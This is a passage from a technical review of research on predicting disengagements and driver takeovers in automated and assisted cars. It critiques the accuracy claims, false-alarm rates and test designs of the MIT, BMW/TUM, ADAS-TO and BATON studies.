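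With this threshold, the system classified 90.4% of the one-second test windows correctly. A window counted as a disengagement if it fell anywhere between five seconds before the handover and one second after it, so a correct alarm could come half a second before the driver took over, or even afterwards. In the final second of that range the driver may already have been steering, and any disagreement would then have been between the network and a person. Kuhn summarises the result as predicting disengagements five seconds in advance with an accuracy of 90%, which is a harder task than the one tested. The original paper gives no accuracy for windows exactly five seconds ahead.

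The test also drew equally from disengagement periods and ordinary driving. On the road, the 6,500 six-second disengagement periods made up only 2.6% of the 420 hours of driving. If the 9.6% error rate applied equally to both kinds of window, about 20% of warnings would be correct, and each hour of driving would contain about 340 seconds of false alarms. Many of those seconds would merge into longer alarms, but a driver would still hear far too many.

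Fridman's team installed the system in a Tesla Model S, with a 23-inch screen over the centre console that showed both steering angles and a warning when they diverged. The system responded in less than 200 milliseconds. In an evening rush-hour demonstration, it appeared to warn the driver of several difficult situations, but the team did not report how many warnings were false.

### A human driver as the reference

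The MIT group used Autopilot's disengagements to identify when a driver had stepped in. Hecker and colleagues instead used recordings of people driving in Switzerland, with no automated car on the road. The recordings consisted of about 150,000 short video sequences with the matching speed and steering wheel angle.

They split the recordings into three equal parts and used the first to train a driving model. The model received four images from a roof-mounted front camera, covering roughly the last second, and the car's recent speed and steering. It predicted the current speed and steering angle without a map or planned route. Its average steering error was 3.66° at the steering wheel.

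They then ran the driving model on the second part and compared its predictions with what the human had done. A failure occurred whenever

|steering angle of the human − predicted angle| ≥ Tₐ, or |speed of the human − predicted speed| ≥ Tₛ.

The thresholds Tₐ and Tₛ set how strict the definition is, and the team tried three pairs, from 5° and 2 km/h up to 10° and 5 km/h. For this step they used recordings the model had not been trained on, because a model does unusually well on its training data, which would have hidden many of its failures.

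The failure predictor was a second network of nearly the same design. It learned to label a scene "hazardous" if the driving model would fail at any point in the next two seconds, and "safe" otherwise. The researchers define scene drivability as how easy a scene is for a particular driving model. The more confident the predictor was that a scene was hazardous, the lower the scene's drivability. They tested only a two-second look-ahead, so the experiment does not show how quickly accuracy falls over longer times.

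The researchers ranked all scenes in the third part of the recordings by predicted difficulty and handed the hardest ones to the human. As a baseline, they gave the human the same amount of driving at regular intervals. The table shows the reported safety gain over this baseline.

| Share of driving by the human | Failure at 5° or 2 km/h | Failure at 7° or 3 km/h | Failure at 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
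| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues do not define the gain. It may be the ratio of failures left under the baseline to failures left with the predictor. It cannot be the share of failures avoided, because it exceeds 100%. Handing over a quarter of the driving at regular intervals would leave about 75% of the failures. If the gain is this ratio, handing over the hardest quarter would leave about 30% under the loosest definition of failure and 63% under the strictest. The researchers suspect that noise in the recorded steering and speed obscured the pattern when even small departures counted as failures.

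The predictor also did better than a method that estimates the driving model's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the output varies. In the drone experiment, too, learning from past errors worked better than relying on the system's own uncertainty.

However, the test counted every scene given to the human as safe, as if the driver had taken control instantly. Two seconds of warning would have been too short even for some of the alert test drivers in California. The result therefore supports the claim that failures follow a pattern more strongly than the claim that a driver could have prevented them.

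### Two safe drivers can disagree

Both car experiments treat disagreement as a sign of danger, but competent drivers often act differently in the same situation. For example, a recorded driver might turn right at a quiet junction, with the steering wheel at 180°. Hecker's driving model is not given the destination and predicts 0°, straight ahead. The difference is far above all three thresholds, so the scene counts as a failure, although driving straight on would have been just as safe.

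This probably happened often. The driving model failed more at junctions than elsewhere, and the researchers attribute this largely to the missing route. Part of the predictor's gain could therefore have come from recognising junctions where the driver might turn. Giving the driving model a route would remove many of these "failures" without making the car safer. The model also failed on sharp corners, in congested traffic and on city streets with many pedestrians, where departing from the human's choice is more likely to matter.

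Differences in speed cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If a driver takes an empty bend at 46 km/h and the model would take it at 50 km/h, the scene counts as a failure under the two stricter definitions. With a wider threshold, such differences no longer count as failures, but neither do small errors that are dangerous, such as drifting towards a cyclist.

*Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018), a survey of ways to assess how drivable a scene is, criticizes Hecker's score for depending heavily on the driving model and giving little insight into what makes a scene hazardous. Dependence on the model is less of a problem for a warning system, which should predict the failures of the car it is installed in, and Hecker's team never claimed that a score would carry over to other models. But anyone who wants to know which roads are difficult for automated cars in general would need new scores for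 each new driving model. Hecker's team acknowledges that it was hard to tell why the predictor had flagged a scene, and suggests that a short reason, such as roadworks or a narrowing road, would make warnings less confusing.

### Two machines can share a blind spot

The reverse problem arises when two systems agree and are both wrong. Suppose roadworks shift a motorway lane to the left, and yellow markings replace the white ones, which are still visible. Autopilot follows the white lines towards the barrier. The second network learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot, so it may well follow the white lines too. If it does, the two steering angles stay nearly equal and the driver gets no warning. Hecker's experiment compared the system with a human driver, who would have followed the yellow lines, so the comparison would have recorded a failure.

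Fridman and colleagues measured shared errors in a separate test with photographs. They gave 50,000 images to two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and assumed that a person would correctly label every image on which the two disagreed. ResNet-50 alone mislabeled 25.2% of the images. Having the person label the 23.3% on which the networks disagreed would reduce the error to 10.7%. Having the person label the same number of randomly chosen images would reduce it only to 19.3%.

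The researchers were surprised that two similar networks, trained on the same data, failed so differently. But both networks gave the same wrong label to 10.7% of the images, which account for 42% of ResNet-50's errors. If the errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on only about 7% of the images, and would rarely have picked the same wrong label from the thousand available.

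Separate training does not solve this. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained networks on small sets of images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even between the most different networks, the correlation of errors was close to 0.60. For two networks that are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong at once is

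p² + ρ·p·(1 − p).

If each network is wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one image in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.60, both are wrong on about 60 in 10,000, so the second network is also wrong on about 60% of the images the first gets wrong. These were simple images, not road scenes, and the correlation for steering could be higher or lower.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though the errors were still far from independent. This suggests that a second system in a car should use a different sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, for its disagreement to be very useful. Even then, as Kuhn points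 out, nothing in theory guarantees that two models will differ noticeably when one of them fails.

### What a replay leaves out

Hecker's driving model made predictions from recorded drives and never controlled the car. Every quarter of a second it received the next set of recorded images, taken from wherever the human had steered, so its errors could not accumulate.

On the road, a small steering error can be worse than a large one if it lasts longer. For example, a model might always steer 3° too far to the right on a straight road at 50 km/h. In the replay, each prediction would be off by 3°, which is below even the strictest threshold, so every scene would count as safe. In a typical car, the front wheels turn about one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel. With 2.8 metres between the axles, the car would be one metre off its line after three seconds and nearly two metres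 off after four. If the model did not correct itself, the car would leave the lane, although the replay data would show no failures.

If a model steers 6° too far for a quarter of a second and then recovers, the car moves sideways by less than two centimetres and points about half a degree off course. The next few steering commands can easily correct this, but under the strictest definition it still counts as a failure in the replay.

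The recorded inputs also make the driving model look more capable than it may be. It received the human's speed from a quarter of a second earlier, and speed changes little in that time. In a car accelerating gently, at 0.6 m/s², a model that repeated the last value would be off by 0.15 m/s, which is the average error that Hecker and colleagues report. In a car that drove itself, the previous speed and steering would result from the model's own driving, including its mistakes.

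In the MIT recordings, by contrast, Autopilot was in control of the car, so they show what its errors led to until somebody took over. A carmaker's test fleet produces the same kind of recording.

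## The BMW and Munich system trained on 2,549 disengagements

Christopher Kuhn, Markus Hofbauer, Goran Petrovic and Eckehard Steinbach used recordings of this kind from BMW's test fleet to predict when a car driving itself around Munich would disengage. In October 2020, Kuhn and colleagues reported an accuracy of more than 80% up to seven seconds ahead, using three months of test drives and a network that received the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected. Two months later, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) added images from the car's camera. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) used the path the car was planning to drive. Kuhn's thesis combines motion, images and planned paths in one predictor.

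### The recordings

The cars were development vehicles running BMW's prototype automated mode on city streets and motorways. Over six months, they drove through junctions, roadworks, snow, rain and fog, and recorded 2,549 disengagements.

Kuhn's 5,098 ten-second recordings, half of them from uneventful driving, last just over 14 hours. The test drives must have been far longer, because 2,549 disengagements in 14 hours would be one every 20 seconds. Kuhn does not give their total length, so an outsider cannot work out how often the car failed. MfgRobots' *TUM AI System Predicts Self‑Driving Car Failures Up to 7 Seconds Early*, which reprints an interview with Steinbach, mistakenly gives 14 hours as the driving time for the test's roughly 2,500 interventions.

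The cars recorded their speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turning ten times a second. On average, their speed barely changed during uneventful recordings, but it started to fall about six seconds before a disengagement and dropped noticeably in the last three. Their rate of turning also fluctuated more before a disengagement, as if they were driving less smoothly.

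Kuhn cut each recording into three-second samples, each starting a tenth of a second after the one before. A recording has 100 measurements and a sample has 30, which gives 100 − 30 + 1 = 71 samples per recording and about 362,000 in total. But neighbouring samples share 29 of their 30 measurements, so the network learned from only 5,098 separate stretches of driving.

Every sample has the same label as its recording. A sample from ten to seven seconds before a disengagement therefore counts as a failure, even if the car was still driving well and the van that later blocked its way was out of sight. This trains the network to detect early signs of failure, but some of these samples may contain none.

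### Predicting from the car's motion

The first predictor uses only the five motion variables. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It can therefore learn that braking followed by a jerk of the steering wheel often precedes a disengagement, while either one alone may be harmless. The network is tiny, with about 20,000 adjustable values, and makes each prediction in less than four milliseconds.

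A bump in the road can disturb the steering for a moment and make the estimated failure probability jump. To smooth out such jumps, Kuhn averaged the latest predictions:

P̄(t) = [P(t) + P(t − 1) + … + P(t − n + 1)] / n

P(t) is the newest prediction, and n is 30, or the number of predictions so far if there are fewer. At ten predictions a second, the average covers three seconds.

Smoothing delays the warning. Suppose the estimate has been steady at 0.2 and jumps to 0.8 when a lorry pulls out. The average passes 0.45 only after 13 predictions, or 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres.

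Kuhn set this predictor's warning threshold at 0.45 instead of 0.5 because he considered a missed failure more dangerous than a false alarm. He did not derive the value from how harmful each error is. With this threshold, the predictor caught 80.0% of failures, and its overall accuracy was 78.2%. Since half the test recordings were uneventful, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 24%.

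The choice of three-second samples may have made the result look slightly better than it should. Kuhn also tried one, two, four and five seconds, and the accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 74.2%. There is no obvious reason for three seconds to be so much better than both two and four. He appears to have compared the lengths on the test recordings, so some of the advantage could be luck.

### Adding the camera and the planned path

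For the second predictor, Kuhn adapted a technique from Fridman's team that condenses a few seconds of video into a single picture. It takes the current image from the front camera and the images from one, two and three seconds earlier, converts them to shades of grey, and subtracts each image from the next:

D(t) = { I(t) − I(t − 1 s), I(t − 1 s) − I(t − 2 s), I(t − 2 s) − I(t − 3 s) }

The three differences become the red, green and blue channels of one picture. Areas that have not changed, such as a clear sky, are close to zero, while moving objects stand out. In one of Kuhn's examples, a car cuts in from the right at a junction. The earliest difference shows the traffic lights, the next shows the car arriving as a grey patch, and the latest shows it blocking the road.

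Since 2,549 failures are few for training an image network, Kuhn started with networks that had already learned to classify more than a million ordinary photographs and retrained only their later layers. The best of the four networks, ResNet50, reached 83.6%. He also produced heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks. In the four examples he shows for ResNet50, these regions were traffic lights, the car ahead and the empty road, which is reassuring, but four examples are few.

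The third predictor uses the car's plans. Ten times a second, the driving system calculates 30 points it plans to reach over the next three seconds. Each plan roughly continues the previous one when the road is clear, but successive plans start to conflict when the system is having difficulty, often before the car's motion shows any sign of trouble. In one recording, the car planned to move into the left lane but stayed in the right one. It planned sharper and sharper turns to get across, then planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

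Some of the early recordings lacked these plans, so Kuhn added another month of driving and retrained all the predictors on the resulting 2,624 disengagements. The final results come from this set, although 2,549 is the better-known number.

Kuhn combined the predictors by averaging their three probabilities and smoothing the result as before. If motion gives 0.3, the camera 0.9 and the plans 0.6, the combined estimate is 0.6. This is called late fusion because each network makes its own prediction first. Kuhn preferred it to a single network with all the inputs, which might have learned to rely on the camera and ignore the rest. Late fusion also shows which input triggered the alarm, and a driver could use that information.

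| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and planned paths | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Motion and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Camera and planned paths | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

The camera contributes most, and adding either of the other inputs raises accuracy by more than three percentage points. Adding both is only 0.3 points better than adding the planned paths alone. That difference is one or two of the roughly 525 test recordings, well within the sampling error.

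Kuhn also rebuilt two earlier methods and tested them on BMW's recordings. The disagreement method from *Arguing Machines*, for which Fridman's team had reported about 90%, reached 56.6%, barely better than guessing. A method that estimates a steering network's uncertainty reached 63.1%. Both were at a disadvantage because neither is trained on recorded failures. The uncertainty also came from networks Kuhn had trained as a stand-in for BMW's software, so the comparison does not show how well BMW's system could have estimated its own uncertainty.

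### What the seven seconds mean

The 89.1% accuracy is an average over all predictions in a recording, including those made at the moment of disengagement, when a warning is useless. The result from seven seconds before disengagement is more relevant to a driver, and there the combined predictor correctly predicted over 86% of failures with a false positive rate below 15%.

Seven seconds is the longest lead time the design allows, because each recording starts ten seconds before the disengagement and the predictor needs three seconds of data before its first prediction. Kuhn's one-second samples allowed a first prediction nine seconds ahead, though with lower accuracy. The recordings are too short to test whether the combined predictor would have done nearly as well at 15 seconds.

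The predictor may have learned to recognise unsafe conditions, although its labels are disengagements. The combined predictor is nearly as accurate at seven seconds as on average, which suggests that it mostly recognises difficult surroundings, such as a busy junction ahead. If it recognised particular hazards, such as a van pulling out, its accuracy should fall steeply as the lead time grows, because the van would not have moved yet. Steinbach's account in the MfgRobots interview fits this explanation. He was most impressed by how early the detections often came, when the scene could still look normal and the traffic at the next junction had not yet become complicated.

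The driver also cannot tell from a warning how much time is left. During training, every sample from a failure recording had the same label, whether it ended seven seconds or half a second before the disengagement, so the predictor cannot distinguish an imminent disengagement from one several seconds away. Steinbach suggests telling drivers that they will need to take control within the next seven seconds, which is about as specific as these labels allow.

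Continuous driving would also change the smoothing. Seven seconds before the disengagement, the system has made only its first prediction from a test recording, so it has no earlier ones to average. In a moving car, the average at that point would include predictions from the previous three seconds, based on data from up to 13 seconds before the disengagement. If the signs of trouble were weaker in that earlier data, the warning would come later than in the test.

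Kuhn also scored each moment separately, so an alarm that was on seven seconds before a disengagement, off at five and on again at two would count as correct twice. His results do not show how many disengagements had a steady warning from seven seconds onwards, or how many alarms would have started long before, when the car first entered the town.

### Low speed as a sign of failure

Kuhn examined the motion predictor's errors and found that it had learned to associate low speed with failure. In the uneventful recordings it classified correctly, the cars were going almost twice as fast as in those it mistook for failures. In the failures it missed, the cars were going over 50% faster than in those it detected. The predictor is therefore likely to raise a false alarm when a car moves slowly through a traffic jam, and it may miss a failure at motorway speed.

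The system also made many of its mistakes during left turns, where an early warning would be especially useful. Motion alone may not be enough to distinguish a left turn that is about to go wrong from one that is just slow.

The camera predictor may partly be measuring speed too. When a car is standing still, consecutive images are almost identical, so the difference picture is nearly blank. At higher speeds, more of the picture changes. Kuhn suspects that the image network learned the typical amount of change for each kind of recording, and made mistakes when the car was unusually slow or fast.

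Low speed is a useful clue, but it makes the test easier than it looks because Kuhn did not match the uneventful recordings to the failures by place or speed. If failures happened mainly at city junctions and many uneventful recordings came from open roads, a predictor could score well by telling the two kinds of road apart. Drivers can already do that. They need to know whether this approach to the junction is more dangerous than the earlier ones that went well.

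Kuhn trained one of his simpler baselines, a classifier, on two numbers from a single planned path, its length and how sharply it bends. Each path covers about three seconds, so its length is essentially a measure of planned speed. The classifier had no information about what had happened before, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.72. The LSTM network, which used three seconds of complete plans, reached 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5, so the two numbers were enough for more than half of the LSTM's improvement over guessing.

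A fairer test would pair each failure with uneventful passes through the same junction, at a similar speed and time of day. Accuracy would probably drop, but Kuhn's results don't show by how much.

### How the test recordings were separated

Kuhn used 80% of the recordings for training, 10% for tuning the networks and 10% for testing. The original test set had 255 failures and 255 uneventful recordings, which suggests that he kept each recording whole when dividing the data. Samples within a recording overlap heavily, so if he had split them between training and testing, the network would have been tested on data almost identical to its training data.

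However, the thesis does not say whether he also separated the training and test data by drive, day or road. Test cars tend to repeat their routes. If a car disengaged at the same junction on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, a random split might put the first two recordings in the training set and the third in the test set. The network could then recognise the junction from its traffic lights and buildings.

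Whether this is a flaw depends on what the predictor is for. Remembering bad junctions is part of the purpose for a fleet that covers the same routes every day, but a test on familiar Munich junctions gives little evidence of how well the predictor would work in a car in Hamburg. The usual remedy is to keep all the recordings from some districts out of training and test only on those.

Kuhn says at one point that the uneventful examples came from recordings without disengagements. If these were entire drives, they may have differed from the failures in weather, route or software version, and the network could also have used any of those differences to tell the two apart.

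### About 54 false alarms an hour

Kuhn's evenly split test set hides how many false alarms a driver would hear. Assume that a car fails once an hour, which is a guess, since BMW's actual rate is unknown. An hour contains 360 ten-second windows, one of which ends in a failure. At a detection rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 15%, the predictor would produce:

- correct alarms: 1 × 0.86 = 0.86 an hour
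- false alarms: 359 × 0.15 ≈ 54 an hour

Only 1.6% of the alarms would be correct. The earlier version with motion and camera data had a false positive rate of 20%, or about 72 false alarms an hour.

As the car becomes more reliable, a larger share of the alarms are false. In the table, the detection rate stays at 86% and the false positive rate at 15%. The last column shows how low the false positive rate would have to be for half the alarms to be right.

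| Failures | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right | False positive rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 8.6 | 53 | 14% | 2.5% |
| 1 an hour | 0.86 | 54 | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| 1 in 10 hours | 0.086 | 54 | 0.16% | 0.024% |
| 1 in 100 hours | 0.0086 | 54 | 0.016% | 0.0024% |

The warnings might be of some use in a prototype that fails ten times an hour, because its safety driver is watching anyway. But the owner of a car that fails once in 100 hours would get more than 6,000 false alarms for each correct warning.

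Counting in ten-second windows is a simplification, because the predictor updates ten times a second and false alarms tend to occur in succession. A false positive rate of 15% means about nine minutes of false alarm in every hour of driving. Given how the motion predictor treats low speed, most of those minutes would probably fall in slow city traffic. A driver in central Munich might therefore hear alarms very often, and a motorway commuter only rarely.

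The 0.24% in the table assumes that the predictor still catches 86% of failures, but it would catch fewer at the stricter threshold. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of failures and of uneventful recordings follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that they reproduce the 86% and 15%. With one failure an hour, a threshold strict enough for half the alarms to be right would then catch only about 8% of failures. The true share could be higher or lower. Kuhn's test is too small to check this, because 0.24% of its roughly 262 uneventful recordings is less than one.

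The even split also makes the network's scores too high to use as probabilities of failure on the road. Half of its training examples were failures, but real driving has 359 uneventful windows for each failure, so the odds have to be divided by 359. A score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one in the training set but 9 to 359 on the road, a probability of about 2.4%. A display like the one in Hopkins's experiment would have to show the driver this corrected probability.

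Failure is still more likely after an alarm, with a chance of about one in 64, up from one in 360. This would help an engineer decide which parts of thousands of hours of recordings to check first. It is much less useful to a driver who has to stop reading at every alarm.

The publicity did not make this clear. TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* (2021) announced that the system could warn self-driving vehicles seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy, but did not give the false positive rate, which was 20%. Steinbach told his interviewer that the method worked about 85% of the time and attributed the other 15% to situations that develop too quickly. His figure is the share of failures that the system catches, but many readers will have taken it to mean that 85% of the warnings are right.

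### Which disengagements it predicts

Kuhn does not report separate results for disengagements triggered by the car and by the driver, though he proposes this for future work. The distinction could matter a great deal because automatic disengagements should be fairly easy to predict when the car approaches one of its safety limits gradually. Suppose that 60% of the disengagements were automatic and the predictor caught 95% of them. It would then reach 86% overall by catching only 72.5% of the manual ones, which Kuhn considers more critical.

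Manual disengagements also depend on the driver. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described taking over before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car, and the researchers note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. One driver said he was sometimes unwilling to find out how the car would handle a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic. BMW's safety drivers had more experience with automated cars than most owners, but they also had to decide at each left turn whether to let the car continue.

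### What the predictor cannot see

Kuhn doubts that any predictor of this kind will catch every failure. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars gives no sign seven seconds earlier, so a predictor can learn at most that pedestrians are common on that street. Kuhn thinks an accuracy above 90% may be possible, and suggests giving the predictor the driving system's list of detected objects and its forecasts of where they will move. This would mean giving up the black-box approach, and engineers would have to adapt the predictor to each driving system.

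Steinbach gives ice as an example of missing information. Repeated braking may be normal on a warm day but a sign of trouble on a slippery road, and the two cases look the same if the camera does not show the ice. Road temperature or wheel slip might help, but neither is among the five motion variables.

For situations that the fleet has never met, where past failures are of little help, Kuhn proposes adding a separate detector for unfamiliar scenes.

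The thesis contains no test on continuous, unselected driving, and lists installing the complete system in a vehicle as future work.

Steinbach points out that seven seconds would also give the car time to plan a safe stop if the driver did not respond. Braking to a stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds, which would leave the driver about 3.5 seconds to react. But with dozens of false alarms an hour, a car that stopped after every unanswered warning would endanger the traffic behind it.

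Kuhn suggests a gentler response, in which the car drives more cautiously when the estimated failure probability gets too high and the predictor checks whether the probability then falls. But the motion predictor treats low speed as a sign of failure, so slowing down as a precaution may raise the estimate and make the car slow down further. Before using the predictor to control the car, engineers would need to train it on recordings in which the car slowed down as a precaution and nothing went wrong.

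## Takeovers recorded in privately owned cars

The BMW recordings came from prototypes with trained safety drivers, but two open datasets from 2026 come from privately owned cars in everyday use. Their results suggest different answers about how early a takeover can be predicted. In *ADAS-TO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 15,659 takeovers from 327 drivers and found that most of the dangerous ones had a visible cue at least three seconds earlier. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,793 takeovers and the driving between them, but their models could hardly predict a takeover even a second or two ahead. Largely the same researchers, at the University of South Florida, built both datasets.

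The drivers had all fitted a device made by comma.ai to their windscreen. It films the road, reads the car's internal data network and runs openpilot, which can steer the car and sometimes control its speed. The device can also record while the factory system drives, as it did in 63% of the ADAS-TO clips. Both systems are Level 2, so the drivers should have been watching the road.

### What counts as a takeover

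ADAS-TO counts a takeover whenever the assistance has been on for at least one second and then stays off for at least one second. This covers what this report has so far called disengagements, whether the driver or the system caused them. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the assistance switches off to ten seconds after. Drivers braked first in 39.6% of the clips, steered first in 25.3% and pressed the accelerator first in 13.5%. In 7.9% they did several things at once. The remaining 13.7% show no driver input when the assistance switched off, so the team attributed those takeovers to the system.

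Most of these takeovers are routine. For example, a driver brakes to turn into a side street, which switches the assistance off, and the takeover is recorded. The team wrote a rule to separate planned takeovers like this one from forced ones. Planned takeovers include turns, lane changes, roundabouts and stops at traffic lights. Forced ones include a vehicle getting too close, a sharp bend, poorly detected lane markings and a system that switches itself off. The rule checks each clip for a series of planned manoeuvres and classes it as forced if none match. Some of the checks use what the driver did after taking over, such as steering or signalling, so the rule can sort recordings but could not run in a moving car.

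Four experts watched 500 of the clips, and the rule's labels matched their judgment on 84%. The errors were concentrated among the clips labeled forced, 23% of which the experts considered planned. A failure predictor trained on clips labeled forced would therefore be given many examples in which nothing had failed.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a follow-up in November 2026, relied on human reviewers instead. The dataset had grown to 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. About 60% of the clips were turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and stop signs. The reviewers kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle. Even someone who watches the whole clip often can't be sure why the driver took over. When the team relabeled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, only 79.4% of the labels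 matched.

### The 285 critical takeovers

To find the dangerous cases in the original dataset, the ADAS-TO team used two standard measures of how close a car is to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is the time until the two would touch if both kept their current speed:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time headway is the time the car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now:

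time headway = gap / own speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind a van doing 90 km/h. The time headway is only 0.72 seconds, so the driver has almost no time to react if the van brakes hard. Yet the closing speed is 2.8 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 7.2 seconds, long enough to seem safe.

The team called a takeover critical if the time to collision was below 3 seconds or the headway was below 0.8 seconds. Of the 285 critical clips, 173 had a short time to collision and 127 had a short headway, with 15 counted in both groups. In the 5,543 clips where the car was closing on a tracked vehicle, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds and the median headway was 2.3 seconds, both well above the thresholds.

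Both measures concern the vehicle ahead, so the filter misses other kinds of danger. A car drifting towards the barrier on an empty motorway, for example, has no time to collision under this definition. The filter may also include ordinary driving. In the team's worked example, the vehicle ahead is braking for a red light, where the assisted car's driver would have had to stop anyway.

### Cues that were visible beforehand

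Wang and colleagues then used a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to identify what had led to each critical takeover. They gave it three images from the front camera, taken five, three and one seconds before the driver intervened, along with the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. They instructed it to describe the lane and the traffic and identify any early visual cue. The model produced three answers for each clip, and a final round merged them into one.

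In 59.3% of the 285 cases, the model found a usable cue at least three seconds before the takeover. Typical cues were the brake lights of the vehicle ahead or a red traffic light. The share was 63.7% for hazards in traffic, 47.4% for bad markings and roadworks, and 37.5% for glare, darkness and wet roads. Three seconds would often be enough for an alert Level 2 driver to respond.

However, the model was given the outcome, and anyone who searches the last few seconds before a known critical event for a cause usually finds one. Asking three times doesn't correct for this, because the model had the same information each time. The result shows that the images contain cues, which any camera-based warning would need, but it doesn't show that a predictor could have used them. Drivers see brake lights ahead many times on any trip through a town, and nearly always nothing happens. To measure how well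 a cue predicts a critical event, the team would have had to ask the model the same question about images from uneventful driving. ADAS-TO can't supply those images, because every clip in it ends in a takeover.

The timing of the cues is also a reason for caution. In 57.2% of the cases, the model found a cue in the earliest image, taken five seconds before the takeover. By three seconds before, only six more clips had one. If the cues were mostly sudden events, such as a car cutting in, far more should have first appeared between those two points. Either the cues were mostly lasting conditions, which are also common in ordinary driving, or the model reported cues that weren't there in early images because it had information that a takeover was coming.

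The driver took over in all 285 cases. The driver may well have seen the brake lights as soon as the camera recorded them, in which case a warning would have added nothing. The clips do not show the driver's face, so it is unclear which drivers had been looking away.

### Takeovers compared with continued driving

In the follow-up, Wang and Zhou supply part of the missing comparison by including both episodes that ended in a disengagement and episodes in which the assistance stayed on. In every episode, the assisted car was closing on a vehicle ahead. Their main sample has 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds.

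They wanted to know whether drivers take over when the assistance brakes later than a person would. They measured looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of the time to collision. They fitted a simple braking model to 822 stretches of manual driving just after a takeover. For each moment of assisted driving, the model uses the situation one second earlier to calculate how a human driver would have responded. Excess looming is the amount by which the actual looming exceeds the looming calculated by the model.

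Suppose an assisted car at 72 km/h is 30 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 3 m/s. Its looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, is 3/30, or 0.10 per second. If it does not brake, the gap a second later is 27 metres and the looming is 0.11. According to the fitted model, a human driver would have slowed by then to a closing speed of about 2 m/s, which gives a looming of about 0.07, so the assisted car's excess is 0.04. In the recordings, each extra 0.01 raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, so this excess roughly doubles them.

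This makes sense as a description of why people lose patience with the assistance, but it adds little to a forecast. A model with closing speed, looming and the car's own speed already reached an AUROC of 0.756, and excess looming raised it to 0.765. At three settings of the alarm threshold, Wang and Zhou obtained these results:

| Episodes without takeover flagged | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 s ahead |
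|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

The last column is the most reliable. The model received no pedal or steering signals, but a driver who starts to brake also changes the closing speed, and the model could have detected that change in the final moments.

The researchers also chose the two kinds of episode differently. For a takeover, they used the approach that was still going on when the assistance disengaged. For the comparison, they used the first suitable approach in a ten-second stretch without driver input. The median speed at the start was about 62 km/h in the takeover group and 81 km/h in the comparison group, so some of the predictor's success may come from speed, as in the BMW data. Wang and Zhou point out that their sample can't be used to calculate false alarms per hour, which would require continuous recordings.

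In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A warning therefore has to come early enough to allow for this further drop, as well as for the time the driver needs to reach the brake.

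### Detecting a takeover and anticipating one

Unlike ADAS-TO, BATON has continuous recordings. The team released it in April 2026 with 129 hours of driving and has since expanded it to 205. The published tests use a fixed 162-hour subset from 150 drivers, with video of the road and the driver. The assistance was on for about 89 of these hours, and a takeover occurred roughly every three minutes of that time. The driver acted first in 92.5% of takeovers.

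That figure creates a problem for anyone who wants to predict takeovers. If a driver touches the brake at 10.0 seconds and the assistance switches off at 10.1, a model that receives the brake signal can confidently "predict" the takeover at 10.05 seconds, but only because the driver is already braking. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, because the input contains information about the answer. It is easy to overlook, since the pedal reading comes before the takeover in the log. In the follow-up to ADAS-TO, drivers had begun to brake or steer before the disengagement in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

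Wang and colleagues therefore set two separate tasks. In both, the model gets five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within one, three or five seconds. The published scores are for the three-second horizon. For both tasks, the team removed the signals that directly reveal whether the assistance is on.

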